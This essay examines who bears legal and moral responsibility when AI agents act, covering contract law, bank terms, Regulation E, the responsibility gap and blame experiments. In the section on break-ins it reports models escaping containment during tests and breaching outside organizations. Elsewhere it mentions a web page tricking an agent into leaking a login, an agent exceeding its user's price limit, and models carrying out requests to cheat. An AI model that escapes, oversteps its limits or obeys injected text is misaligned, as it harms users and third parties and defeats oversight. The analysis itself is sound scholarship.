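Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Section 14, which the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) quotes, allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. An electronic agent is a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without human review. The traveler's agent and the airline's booking system both fit that definition, so she can't argue that two programs are unable to make a contract.

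Section 14 does not specify whose contract it is. In their commentary, the drafters treat the program as a tool and reason that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They mostly had simple programs in mind, but they foresaw that artificial intelligence might let software learn from experience and act autonomously, and they expected courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

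The traveler might have done better with a human travel agent. A travel agent who ignored her $300 limit would have exceeded their actual authority. She would still owe the fare if the travel agent had apparent authority, meaning that her own conduct had led the airline to reasonably believe the agent could buy the ticket, but she could try to recover the money from them. Without apparent authority, the airline would have to pursue the travel agent instead of her. Software has no money to recover, and although she could claim against its developer, the developer's terms of service probably limit what it owes her.

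Section 10 of UETA lets someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's program undo it if the program gave them no chance to correct it, provided they report it promptly and haven't benefited. That would help a person who typed "11" instead of "1" on a website with no confirmation page, but the section fits badly when the customer's own agent made the mistake. A longstanding US rule requiring airlines to allow free cancellation within 24 hours wouldn't help her either, because it covers only flights booked at least a week ahead.

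### When the seller should have known

In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, with an exception for unexpected actions. For example, when a buyer's system makes a purchase the buyer could not reasonably have expected, the seller can't rely on that purchase if the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it.

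The traveler can probably meet the first condition, but not the second. People buy expensive tickets to Denver at short notice every day, and the airline had no way of knowing that this customer wanted a cheap one. If the agent had bought 40 seats in the name of one passenger, the airline should have noticed. Ordinary American contract law similarly sometimes releases a party from a contract made by mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake.

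This test is harder to apply when nobody on either side was paying attention. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to do so in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange had led trading programs to trade currencies at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority looked at what the programmer of the software that profited from the trades knew and intended, mainly when he wrote it. He hadn't set out to exploit a mistake, so the exchange had no right to reverse the trades.

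The traveler would almost always lose under that approach, because whoever programmed the airline's system did so long before she made her request. A better test would be based on what information the airline's system received. If the agent had sent her $300 limit with the order, the airline would have had proof in its own records that she didn't want a $1,140 ticket. Payment companies are starting to build such limits. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes a system in which cardholders set spending limits and preferred merchants, and the agent can act only within them.

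### When a company's software speaks or decides for it

Companies have also tried to deny responsibility for their software. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. According to the chatbot, customers could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but the page it linked to on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

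In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and awarded C$650.88 in damages. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and saw no reason for a customer to check one part of the website against another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the ruling as authority on a deployer's responsibility for what its software does. The ruling is weak authority because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault.

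The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have avoided liability. The traveler can't use that defense, because she is bound by a purchase rather than liable for careless advice. This is because Air Canada's chatbot was a recommending system, whose answer had no effect until Moffatt bought a ticket, while the traveler's agent made the purchase itself.

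*Mobley v. Workday* is a lawsuit against a company whose software helps employers decide whom to hire. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

American laws against job discrimination cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet, which takes no part in the decision. Workday maintains that its customers make the hiring decisions. Under this theory, the "agent" is Workday, a company that can pay damages, and its software is still treated as a tool.

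In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. People aged 40 and over can join if they have applied for jobs through the platform since September 2020 and it did not recommend them. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

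If Mobley's theory succeeds, it will matter most for errors with a shared cause. An applicant who sues one employer can at best change how that employer hires. A vendor whose software screens applicants for thousands of employers could correct the same fault for all of them, and sharing the liability would give it a reason to do so.

### The banks' terms

The traveler may ask her bank to return the $1,140. Banks have been preparing for such requests. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems because of the risk to clients and the bank. A spokesperson said that the bank blocks agents it detects trying to get in with a customer's credentials (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). The bank does support data sharing that customers authorize through specialized companies.

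Under JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), last updated in March, a customer who lets an agent use their login authorizes whatever it does. The bank will treat the agent's instructions as if the customer had given them personally. The customer is responsible if the agent misinterprets an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. "Agent" here includes software that isn't autonomous, so the clause could cover a simple budgeting app.

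Customers must also monitor their agents, since the bank won't automatically screen what agents do for "predictability, practicality or appropriateness". The agreement therefore makes the traveler a human on the loop, although she bought the agent so that she wouldn't have to supervise a booking and was asleep when the agent acted.

In late November, Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reported similar warnings from two other large banks. The details differ from bank to bank, for example between Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* and Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026).

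| Bank | Whose access the clause covers | When the customer answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Any software acting for someone | Even if the agent misreads instructions or exceeds its authority |
| Truist, from January 14, 2027 | AI agents, none of which the bank has approved so far | Until the customer changes the login or tells the bank, subject to applicable law |
| Bank of America | "Another person" whom the customer lets use the password | Even if that person exceeds their authority, until the customer tells the bank |

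These terms are more definite than some bankers' remarks. TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues* quotes Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan's head of merchant services, asking whether an agent could "hallucinate and buy something we didn't tell it to buy". He said it wasn't clear who would be responsible for fixing that.

### Does the law on unauthorized transfers help?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 voids any agreement, including a bank's terms, that waives a customer's rights under the act. The act and its main rule, Regulation E, limit what customers lose when somebody takes money from their account without authority. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, customers lose at most $50 if they report the transfer within two days of discovering it and at most $500 if they report it within 60 days, with no limit after that. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorized.

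If the ticket counted as unauthorized and the traveler called her bank that morning, she would lose $50 and the bank would lose $1,090. If the ticket counted as authorized, she would lose the whole $1,140.

The second outcome is more likely, because Regulation E makes an exception for customers who hand over their access details. Someone who lends a cousin a debit card for groceries is responsible if the cousin buys a television with it, at least until they tell the bank that the cousin may no longer use the card. Banks will argue that giving an agent a login is the same as lending the card.

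The traveler could reply that the exception covers access details given to a "person", and that software isn't one. That argument could backfire, because a transfer is unauthorized only if a "person" other than the customer starts it. If the agent isn't a person, perhaps nobody but the traveler started the transfer. A court might also decide that she gave her details to the company running the agent, which is legally a person, so the exception applies. To count as unauthorized, the transfer must also have given the customer no benefit, and she got a plane ticket.

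Her case would be much stronger if a criminal had taken control of the agent. Suppose a malicious web page tricks it into revealing her login, and a thief uses the login to take $800. The exception doesn't apply to someone who got access details by fraud, so the limits should protect her, even though JPMorgan's terms put the entire risk of fraudulent use of a login on the customer. If the web page instead gets the agent to send the $800 itself, the thief never had her login. The Consumer Bankers Association lists compromised agents among the issues the law hasn't settled.

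Paying by credit card may not protect a customer from liability for an AI agent's purchases. Federal rules cap a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use at $50, but the cap does not apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The card networks' zero-liability policies are more generous, but they too are limited to unauthorized transactions and may not cover a purchase by an agent the customer chose. An agent might also pay in cryptocurrency to get lower fees, and these protections may not apply to such payments.

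In June 2026, Representative Bill Foster of Illinois questioned whether the law offered enough certainty about payments that go wrong because of an AI agent, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from such payments to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

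The banks have a reasonable argument about the Denver ticket, because the bank paid a real airline for a real ticket, the login was correct, and the bank couldn't have known about the $300 limit. Making customers pay for fraud is less reasonable, because banks are far better at detecting it. Neither the banks' terms nor Regulation E makes the agent's developer pay, even though only the developer can make the agent keep to a price limit.

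In theory the traveler could sue the developer, but lawyers, bankers and consumer advocates at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium in the fall of 2025 doubted that many people would bring such small claims. The legal fees could be large, and most providers of online tools use arbitration clauses to rule out class actions. JPMorgan Chase does the same, but customers can opt out within 60 days and can still go to small-claims court. A small-claims judge can order a refund for one ticket but is unlikely to discover that the same fault has cost 10,000 other people money.

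A company can also choose to take on the loss. Tearsheet reports that American Express is introducing protection for purchases that AI agents make. It has a commercial reason, because people who fear a $1,140 mistake won't give an agent their card. The card networks adopted zero-liability policies for much the same reason.

### Break-ins by models under test

The traveler chose to use an agent, and the airline chose to sell tickets online. Hugging Face and the other outsiders whose systems OpenAI's models compromised during cybersecurity tests made no such choice. OpenAI disclosed the break-ins in July 2026. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, notes that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in its own August review. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reports that Anthropic's models also escaped during testing and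 breached other organizations. Hong mentions that rogue agents also reached a public Medicare statistics service.

An organization in that position has to find out what the intruder saw and changed, and whether the intruder is still there. No contract between the organization and the laboratory sets out who pays for this work. Calling the incident a warning shot does not amount to accepting legal liability for it.

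On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about its safety. The alleged cyberattacks include the one on Hugging Face. California doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face, because its allegations concern what the company did before the break-in and what it told the public.

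Prosecuting someone for the hacking itself would be much harder. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Its British counterpart requires that the person knew the access was unauthorized. An employee who broke into Hugging Face by hand would have both committed the act and intended it. In these incidents the model carried out the act, and a court can't convict a model. The employees running the test presumably meant the model to attack only practice targets.

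Older doctrines on crimes committed through somebody else don't solve this problem. A burglar who sends a six-year-old through a window is guilty of burglary, because the law treats the child as an innocent agent and looks to the adult's intent. That doctrine applies only if an adult intended the burglary. A corporation can commit a crime through an employee, but usually only if the employee had a guilty state of mind.

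A court may view a laboratory's state of mind differently after its first incident. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model escapes in one test in 200 and the laboratory runs 1,000 more tests. Each test will probably pass without an escape, but the chance of at least one escape is over 99 percent. Criminal law often treats people as knowing that something will happen if they are practically certain of it. It is unclear whether a court would apply that rule to a series of tests, and even if it did, knowledge wouldn't satisfy a statute that requires intent.

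Legislators could instead punish carelessness. The US Clean Water Act makes some negligent pollution a crime, so a company can't avoid prosecution by showing that nobody intended the spill. A similar law for AI tests would have to define adequate containment, which is difficult while the methods are changing quickly.

### A tool, an employee or a piece of evidence?

Lawyers have proposed several ways of fitting agents into the law, and each handles some of these cases better than others.

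Treating the agent as a tool has the advantage that courts already do so, but the consequences vary greatly between areas of law. In contract law, the user answers for everything the tool does, so the traveler pays for her ticket however careful she was. In accident law, Hugging Face would have to prove carelessness or a defect inside another company's laboratory. The law therefore makes recovery easier for the airline than for Hugging Face, which is backwards, because the airline chose to deal with software and can build its website to catch odd orders, while Hugging Face had no say in whether to deal with the agent.

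Treating the agent as an employee would help strangers more. Vicarious liability is the rule that makes a restaurant pay for its courier's carelessness, and a legislature or a bold court would first have to extend it to software. Hugging Face would then only have to show that the model did something that would have been wrongful if a person had done it. OpenAI might answer that the model acted outside its assigned task, as employers argue when a delivery driver crashes on a private errand. But an employer is usually still liable when an employee does the assigned job by forbidden means, and that seems the closer comparison for a model that was told to hack and hacked the wrong target.

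Comparing the user to an employer works less well for consumers. A traveler, for example, would become the employer of a system she can't train or inspect. A court could treat the developer as the employer instead, but it would then need a rule for users who give reckless instructions.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using an agent's behavior as evidence about the people behind it, without making software a legal person. After a harm, a court would examine the system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as an indication of how much care people had taken. The court would then draw a graph connecting the developer, the company that adapted the model, the deployer and the user, and divide responsibility among them.

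In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can say that they asked only for a report, and the developer can say that its product has many lawful uses. Examining the system might reveal that the developer trained it to gather as much material as possible and included no check on copyright. A similar examination might reveal why the traveler's agent ignored her limit, for instance because its developer had rewarded it for completing bookings quickly.

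This is a sensible way to investigate negligence but a much less convincing way to prove intent, because a model's apparent goals may not come from its developers. They train it on examples and rewards, and it can learn to do things they never wanted. If a model purposefully breaks into Hugging Face, that may be evidence of poor training or weak containment, but it isn't evidence that an engineer wanted the break-in. The analysis would also require records and expert witnesses, which nobody will pay for in a dispute over a $1,140 ticket.

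| Model of the agent | The traveler's ticket | The break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | She pays, unless the airline should have known | The laboratory pays if it was careless |
| Employee | She probably pays, as the employer | The laboratory pays even if it was careful |
| Evidence of human fault | May support a claim against the developer | Helps to prove carelessness, but not intent |

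The law can use different models for different purposes. The tool rule, with an exception for obvious mistakes, suits contracts, because sellers need to know that an order is valid. The employee rule suits harm to strangers, because it makes whoever runs the agent pay for the risk. Evidence about design is most useful later, when the user and the developer argue over who should bear the cost. The developer's share is currently the least certain. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that the remaining gaps in liability mainly concern model developers.

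Mukherjee and Chang also point to ancient Rome, where enslaved people had no legal personality but many ran businesses with a fund their master had set aside. Creditors could sue the master for the whole debt if he had ordered the transaction, but only up to the value of the fund if it merely related to the business.

The traveler could set a similar limit today by giving her agent a $300 prepaid card and no bank login. The airline's system would then decline the $1,140 purchase. A fund of this kind works for sellers, who can check that a card is good before they hand over a ticket. It would not work for Hugging Face, which never agreed to deal with the agent and could suffer losses far larger than any fund the agent's user chose to provide. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents unless they could manage and insure the risk. That is a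 good reason to require insurance along with liability, as Britain does for cars.

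## Is anyone morally to blame, and whom do people blame?

An insurer can compensate a crash victim even if nobody did anything wrong. But victims and their families usually also want to know who is to blame, and some philosophers argue that when a learning machine causes the harm, nobody may be.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He says the manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns their house down with a candle has only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

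A machine that keeps learning after its sale fits neither case. Matthias imagines an office elevator that adapts to passenger traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The building's staff gave no wrong command. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also couldn't have removed every such error in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

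The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Some machines do harm that nobody both controlled and could have foreseen.
3. A machine can't deserve blame.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for that harm.

People aren't always troubled when nobody is to blame for an accident. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, people accept the loss. Other harms, such as a missed meeting, hardly call for someone to blame. A responsibility gap arises only when a harm does call for someone to blame and nobody meets the conditions for blame.

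In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines a robot aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

The programmers may not be to blame, since they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns can act in ways they never intended. The case for blaming the commander seems stronger, because an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow still thinks it unfair to punish the commander, because the aircraft, unlike a shell, chose what to hit. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. If engineers ever built one that could, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's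 death, which would undermine one reason for building it, to spare soldiers.

Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control fully and too young to deserve punishment. He adds the premise that an army may use a weapon only if someone can normally answer for the deaths it causes, and concludes that armies should not use these weapons. His argument concerns machines more autonomous than those of 2007. He considered the 2007 machines morally similar to other long-range weapons.

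### Blame for the decision to deploy

The most common reply rejects premise 2 on the grounds that blame can rest on control over an earlier decision. A drunk driver who passes out controls nothing at the moment of the crash, but people blame them for getting into the car. Similarly, a general who sends out a weapon that picks its own victims controls the decision to send it and can foresee the kind of harm that may follow. The example of child soldiers actually supports this reply. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting and using them, without needing to show that he controlled each child's actions.

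Chan and colleagues similarly compare the people behind an AI system to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm. They add that blaming individual developers isn't enough, because economic incentives and company culture also push developers to release systems.

Matthias partly anticipated the reply. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling learning elevators without proper warnings, but suggests there may have been no safer alternative. He says society can't do without learning machines for tasks such as planetary exploration and medical diagnosis. That defense fits a Mars rover better than the benefits computer at Michigan's unemployment agency, because the agency had human fraud investigators and laid them off.

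The reply works less well when the people who deployed the system were careful. Suppose a city allows driverless taxis after thorough testing, and they injure far fewer people than human drivers did. One of them then kills a cyclist because of a fault that no test had revealed. The decision to allow the taxis was right, so it would be odd to blame anyone for the death. Premise 2 is true in this case, but such cases are familiar. When a patient dies of a rare reaction to a well-tested vaccine, few people would insist that someone is to blame. The reply therefore closes most of the gap, and what remains is close to an ordinary accident.

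Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for autonomous weapons in advance. This challenges premise 1, because accepting the blame takes the place of control and foresight. A general who had to accept such responsibility would probably ask harder questions before deploying the weapons. But volunteering for blame doesn't make somebody deserve it, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence isn't guilty of his crime.

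### Does it matter if nobody is to blame?

Responsibility involves more than blame (culpability). A person may have to explain their reasons to someone they have harmed (moral accountability), and an official may have to account for a decision to the public (public accountability). People can also have a duty to prevent the next harm (active responsibility). Philosophers distinguish between gaps in these four kinds of responsibility.

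These gaps can occur separately. In the taxi example, nobody is culpable, but the company can still explain the crash and correct the software. In Robodebt, officials had received legal advice against the method, so there were people to blame, but the recipients of the debts struggled to get an explanation. The distinction shows that somebody may still have to answer for what happened even if nobody is to blame, though it doesn't refute any of Matthias's premises. It is also useful in practice, because an organization can assign the duty to explain and prevent harm in advance, but it can't assign guilt.

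*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument as resting on an incoherent idea, a weapon that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. This would leave no room for a machine that is more than a tool but less than a moral agent, which seems too strict. A dog that bites a child has made a choice of some kind, but it isn't guilty, and it wasn't carrying out its owner's decision.

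The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, partly because he thinks people can hold machines responsible in some ways. This challenges premise 3. People can criticize a machine, correct it or take it out of service. But premise 3 still holds for current systems, because a grieving family would get little from these responses when the machine can't feel remorse or understand what it did.

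Another philosopher, Peter Königs, questions when responsibility gaps occur and, even where they do, why anyone should worry about them. The strongest form of his second challenge, which is persuasive for cars, is that society can get most of the benefits of blame by other means. Insurance can compensate victims, liability can encourage companies to be careful, and an investigation can establish what happened.

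It is less persuasive for weapons, because Sparrow thinks killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin". But his rule can lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers occupying a town would unlawfully kill ten civilians in a year and be to blame for every death, while robots would kill two with nobody to blame. Sparrow's rule favors the soldiers, which is hard to justify to the eight additional victims. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow later made an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some circumstances, although he still found it troubling.

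John Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients with equal claims to it. Whichever patient a doctor chooses, the other may die, and the doctor may feel guilty for life. Letting a machine choose would spare the doctor that burden. Danaher challenges the assumption that such a harm calls for someone to blame, and his argument works when there is no right answer. But somebody still has to choose the machine's rule, so part of the burden passes to whoever wrote the hospital's policy. The argument also doesn't excuse a bank whose software wrongly refuses a loan, because that decision had a right answer.

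### The moral crumple zone

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyzes several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. According to EPIC, an organization for ethnographers in industry, Elish's comparison is that the human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

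On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. It was the first time an automated car had killed a pedestrian. Uber employed a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and take over if the software failed.

Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but the software kept changing how it classified her and didn't correctly predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and Vasquez had been looking at her phone.

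A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability in 2019. The following year, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

Vasquez had enough control and foresight to deserve some blame under premise 1, so she was not simply a scapegoat. Her job was to watch the road, and the police concluded that an attentive operator could have stopped in time. But Uber had relied on one person to stay alert through hours of monotony, with little to protect a pedestrian if that person looked away. Because Vasquez and Uber were treated differently, the criminal case dealt with only part of what went wrong. That doesn't prove the prosecutors were biased, since poor safety management isn't always a crime.

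Other drivers have a better excuse, which is that they couldn't take over in time. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, point out that people hold drivers primarily responsible even though drivers have trouble taking over immediately when the automation fails. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that if people typically can't intervene in time, a state that convicts them falsely declares that they did wrong, since failing to do the impossible isn't wrong.

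### Meaningful human control over weapons

Armies could create the same problem by requiring a human to approve each attack. Many campaigners and diplomats want "meaningful human control" over weapons. People define the phrase differently, but it generally implies that someone understands an attack and really decides whether it should happen. When Sparrow asked the manager of a US Army robotics program about this, the manager quickly insisted that a human would approve any decision to fire.

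Sparrow accepted that such a rule would avoid his dilemma for a while, but doubted that it would last. Air combat may become too fast for human decisions. An enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, so a weapon that works without it will have an advantage. Once one country has such weapons, others will have a strong reason to build them too.

A human's approval may also mean less than it seems. Sparrow describes software that interprets a fighter pilot's radar data and shows nearby aircraft as icons marked friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the software to identify the target. If an icon is wrong and the pilot has no other way to identify the aircraft, the pilot lacks the knowledge needed to deserve blame for the decision. The pilot could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the software's error. Meaningful human control therefore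 requires much the same things as fair blame: information, enough time to use it and a real ability to refuse.

### How people divide the blame for a crash

Awad and Levine (2020) tested how the public assigns blame when a human and a machine share control of a car. In their first study, 786 Americans read about imaginary cars with a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. A pedestrian died in every story. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

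In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the backup driver, whether human or machine. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to intervene, as in Tempe. Both drivers had made a mistake, but participants rated the human about 17 points more blameworthy than the machine.

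A second study added cars with only one driver. The table shows how participants rated the machine, or the company behind it, when it failed to avoid the pedestrian.

| Who was driving | Average rating of the machine or company |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75.6 |
| Machine, with a human as backup | 59.5 |
| Human, with a machine as backup | 48.5 |

The machine's failure was much the same each time, but people put more blame on the machine and its maker when no human was in the car, so a human's presence seems to have drawn blame away from the machine. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, similarly found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation.

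Awad and Levine warn that juries may let manufacturers off too lightly when both the human and the machine make mistakes. Their later results weaken this warning. The difference in blame between human and machine fell to about 11 points when they presented the stories as realistic newspaper articles, and it was only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The participants also knew the crashes were imaginary, and they didn't hear evidence or deliberate as a jury would. The jury in the Florida Autopilot case blamed the driver more than Tesla, but it still punished the company heavily.

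### Delegating to avoid blame

If blame falls on whoever is closest to the harm, people have a reason to put someone else in that position. Bartling and Fischbacher tested this with real money in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). They put students in groups of four and gave each group 20 points. Player A could split the points fairly, with 5 each, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the other two. Player A could also leave the choice to B. One of the two players who stood to lose could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

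| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A left it to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Player A avoided more than two thirds of the punishment by delegating to B. Delegation was also A's most profitable option. When punishment was possible, 56 percent of A players delegated, compared with 17 percent when it was not.

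Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility based on how much each person's action raises the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose people initially think an unfair split is 30 percent likely. A delegates to B, which raises the probability to 40 percent, and B then makes the unfair split certain. Of the 70-point rise, A caused 10 points and B caused 60, so A bears one seventh of the responsibility and B six sevenths. This measure predicted punishment better than theories based only on outcomes or intentions.

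The measure assigns no blame to chance, so an A player who raises the probability of an unfair split by rolling a die is fully responsible if the result is unfair. But participants in the die experiment were more lenient. They took 4.64 points from A players who chose the unfair split themselves, and about a third less from those who left the choice to the die.

The experiment didn't include software, which resembles a die in some ways and a deputy in others. A manager who delegates to a program may escape some of the blame if people see it as a device, and more if they see it as a decision-maker. A human deputy at least suffers the punishment that the person in charge avoids, but software can't, because it has no points to lose.

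### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people behave worse when a machine carries out the act. In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to instruct a simple program to do it.

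| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Cheating increased as the instructions became vaguer. To cheat, participants who wrote rules had to tell the program explicitly to report a one as a six, whereas those with the dial could ask for profit and leave the method of misreporting to the program. In a second study, people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did cheated at almost the same rates.

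The figure for the dial probably exaggerates dishonesty. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so participants who turned it at random would have seemed honest about 14 percent of the time. The stakes were also tiny. But the rule-writers did not have a vague dial that could confuse them or give them an excuse, and they were still about 20 percentage points less honest than people who reported for themselves.

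In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. They weren't significantly more likely to ask the model to cheat than to ask the human. In a version about declaring income for tax, the difference was significant but small. People told the models to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average, compared with 85.0 percent for human agents.

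Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models carried out about 95 percent of such requests in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. A human intermediary with a conscience can therefore prevent some wrongdoing, as Michigan's caseworkers may have done when they seldom accused people of fraud.

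The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was a line at the end of the user's message that explicitly prohibited misreporting. General reminders about honesty were much less effective for most of the models. This is discouraging because developers can't write a separate prohibition for every way of cheating.

Delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation encouraged cooperation in a game where a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough to a shared fund. One possible reason is that players who have to set a strategy in advance think more about the group's goal. The die-roll task had no shared goal, and the easiest way to earn more was to lie.

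### Where the blame goes

Taking the human out of the loop seldom removes blame, because in most of the cases that worry people, someone chose to use the machine knowing roughly what could go wrong. That person deserves blame if the choice was careless, even if nobody could have predicted the particular harm. If the choice was reasonable, there may be nobody to blame, as was true of many accidents before machines could learn.

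When there is no human operator to blame, people blame the machine and the company more, which is usually fairer than blaming someone in Vasquez's position for everything. But a human who remains in a nominal role can still draw blame away from the people who designed the system.

The experiments also suggest that machines make some wrongdoing easier, because they follow instructions that many people would refuse and because users can avoid spelling out what they want. Those users still bear some blame. Someone who turned the dial to "maximize profit" controlled the setting and could have guessed that the program would have to misreport the rolls. A bank manager who tells software to maximize profit and never asks how it chooses whom to refuse is in much the same position.

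## What can replace the check that the human provided?

A loan officer who reads each refusal stops some errors, slows the rest, notices patterns, gives reasons, answers for the decision and occasionally makes an exception. A lender that removes the officer has to find a separate substitute for each of these jobs. For example, it might use a spending limit to stop errors and a log to help explain them, since neither does both.

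### Automatic checks in stock trading

American regulators had to replace a human check in stock trading years before AI agents existed. By 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) banned this practice, known as "naked" access. Since July 2011, brokers have had to use automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake.

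The SEC gave an example of what such a check prevents. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Suppose the broker had set a limit of $5 million. At $6,000 an order, the limit would stop the program after 833 orders, in less than a second, and the exposure would stay below $5 million however long staff took to notice the fault.

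Brokers must check both single orders and the total across orders, according to a summary by SEC staff. Checking single orders can catch a typing error that turns 100 shares into 100,000. Knight Capital's program did its damage in 2012 through millions of small trades, and a limit on the total could have stopped it sooner.

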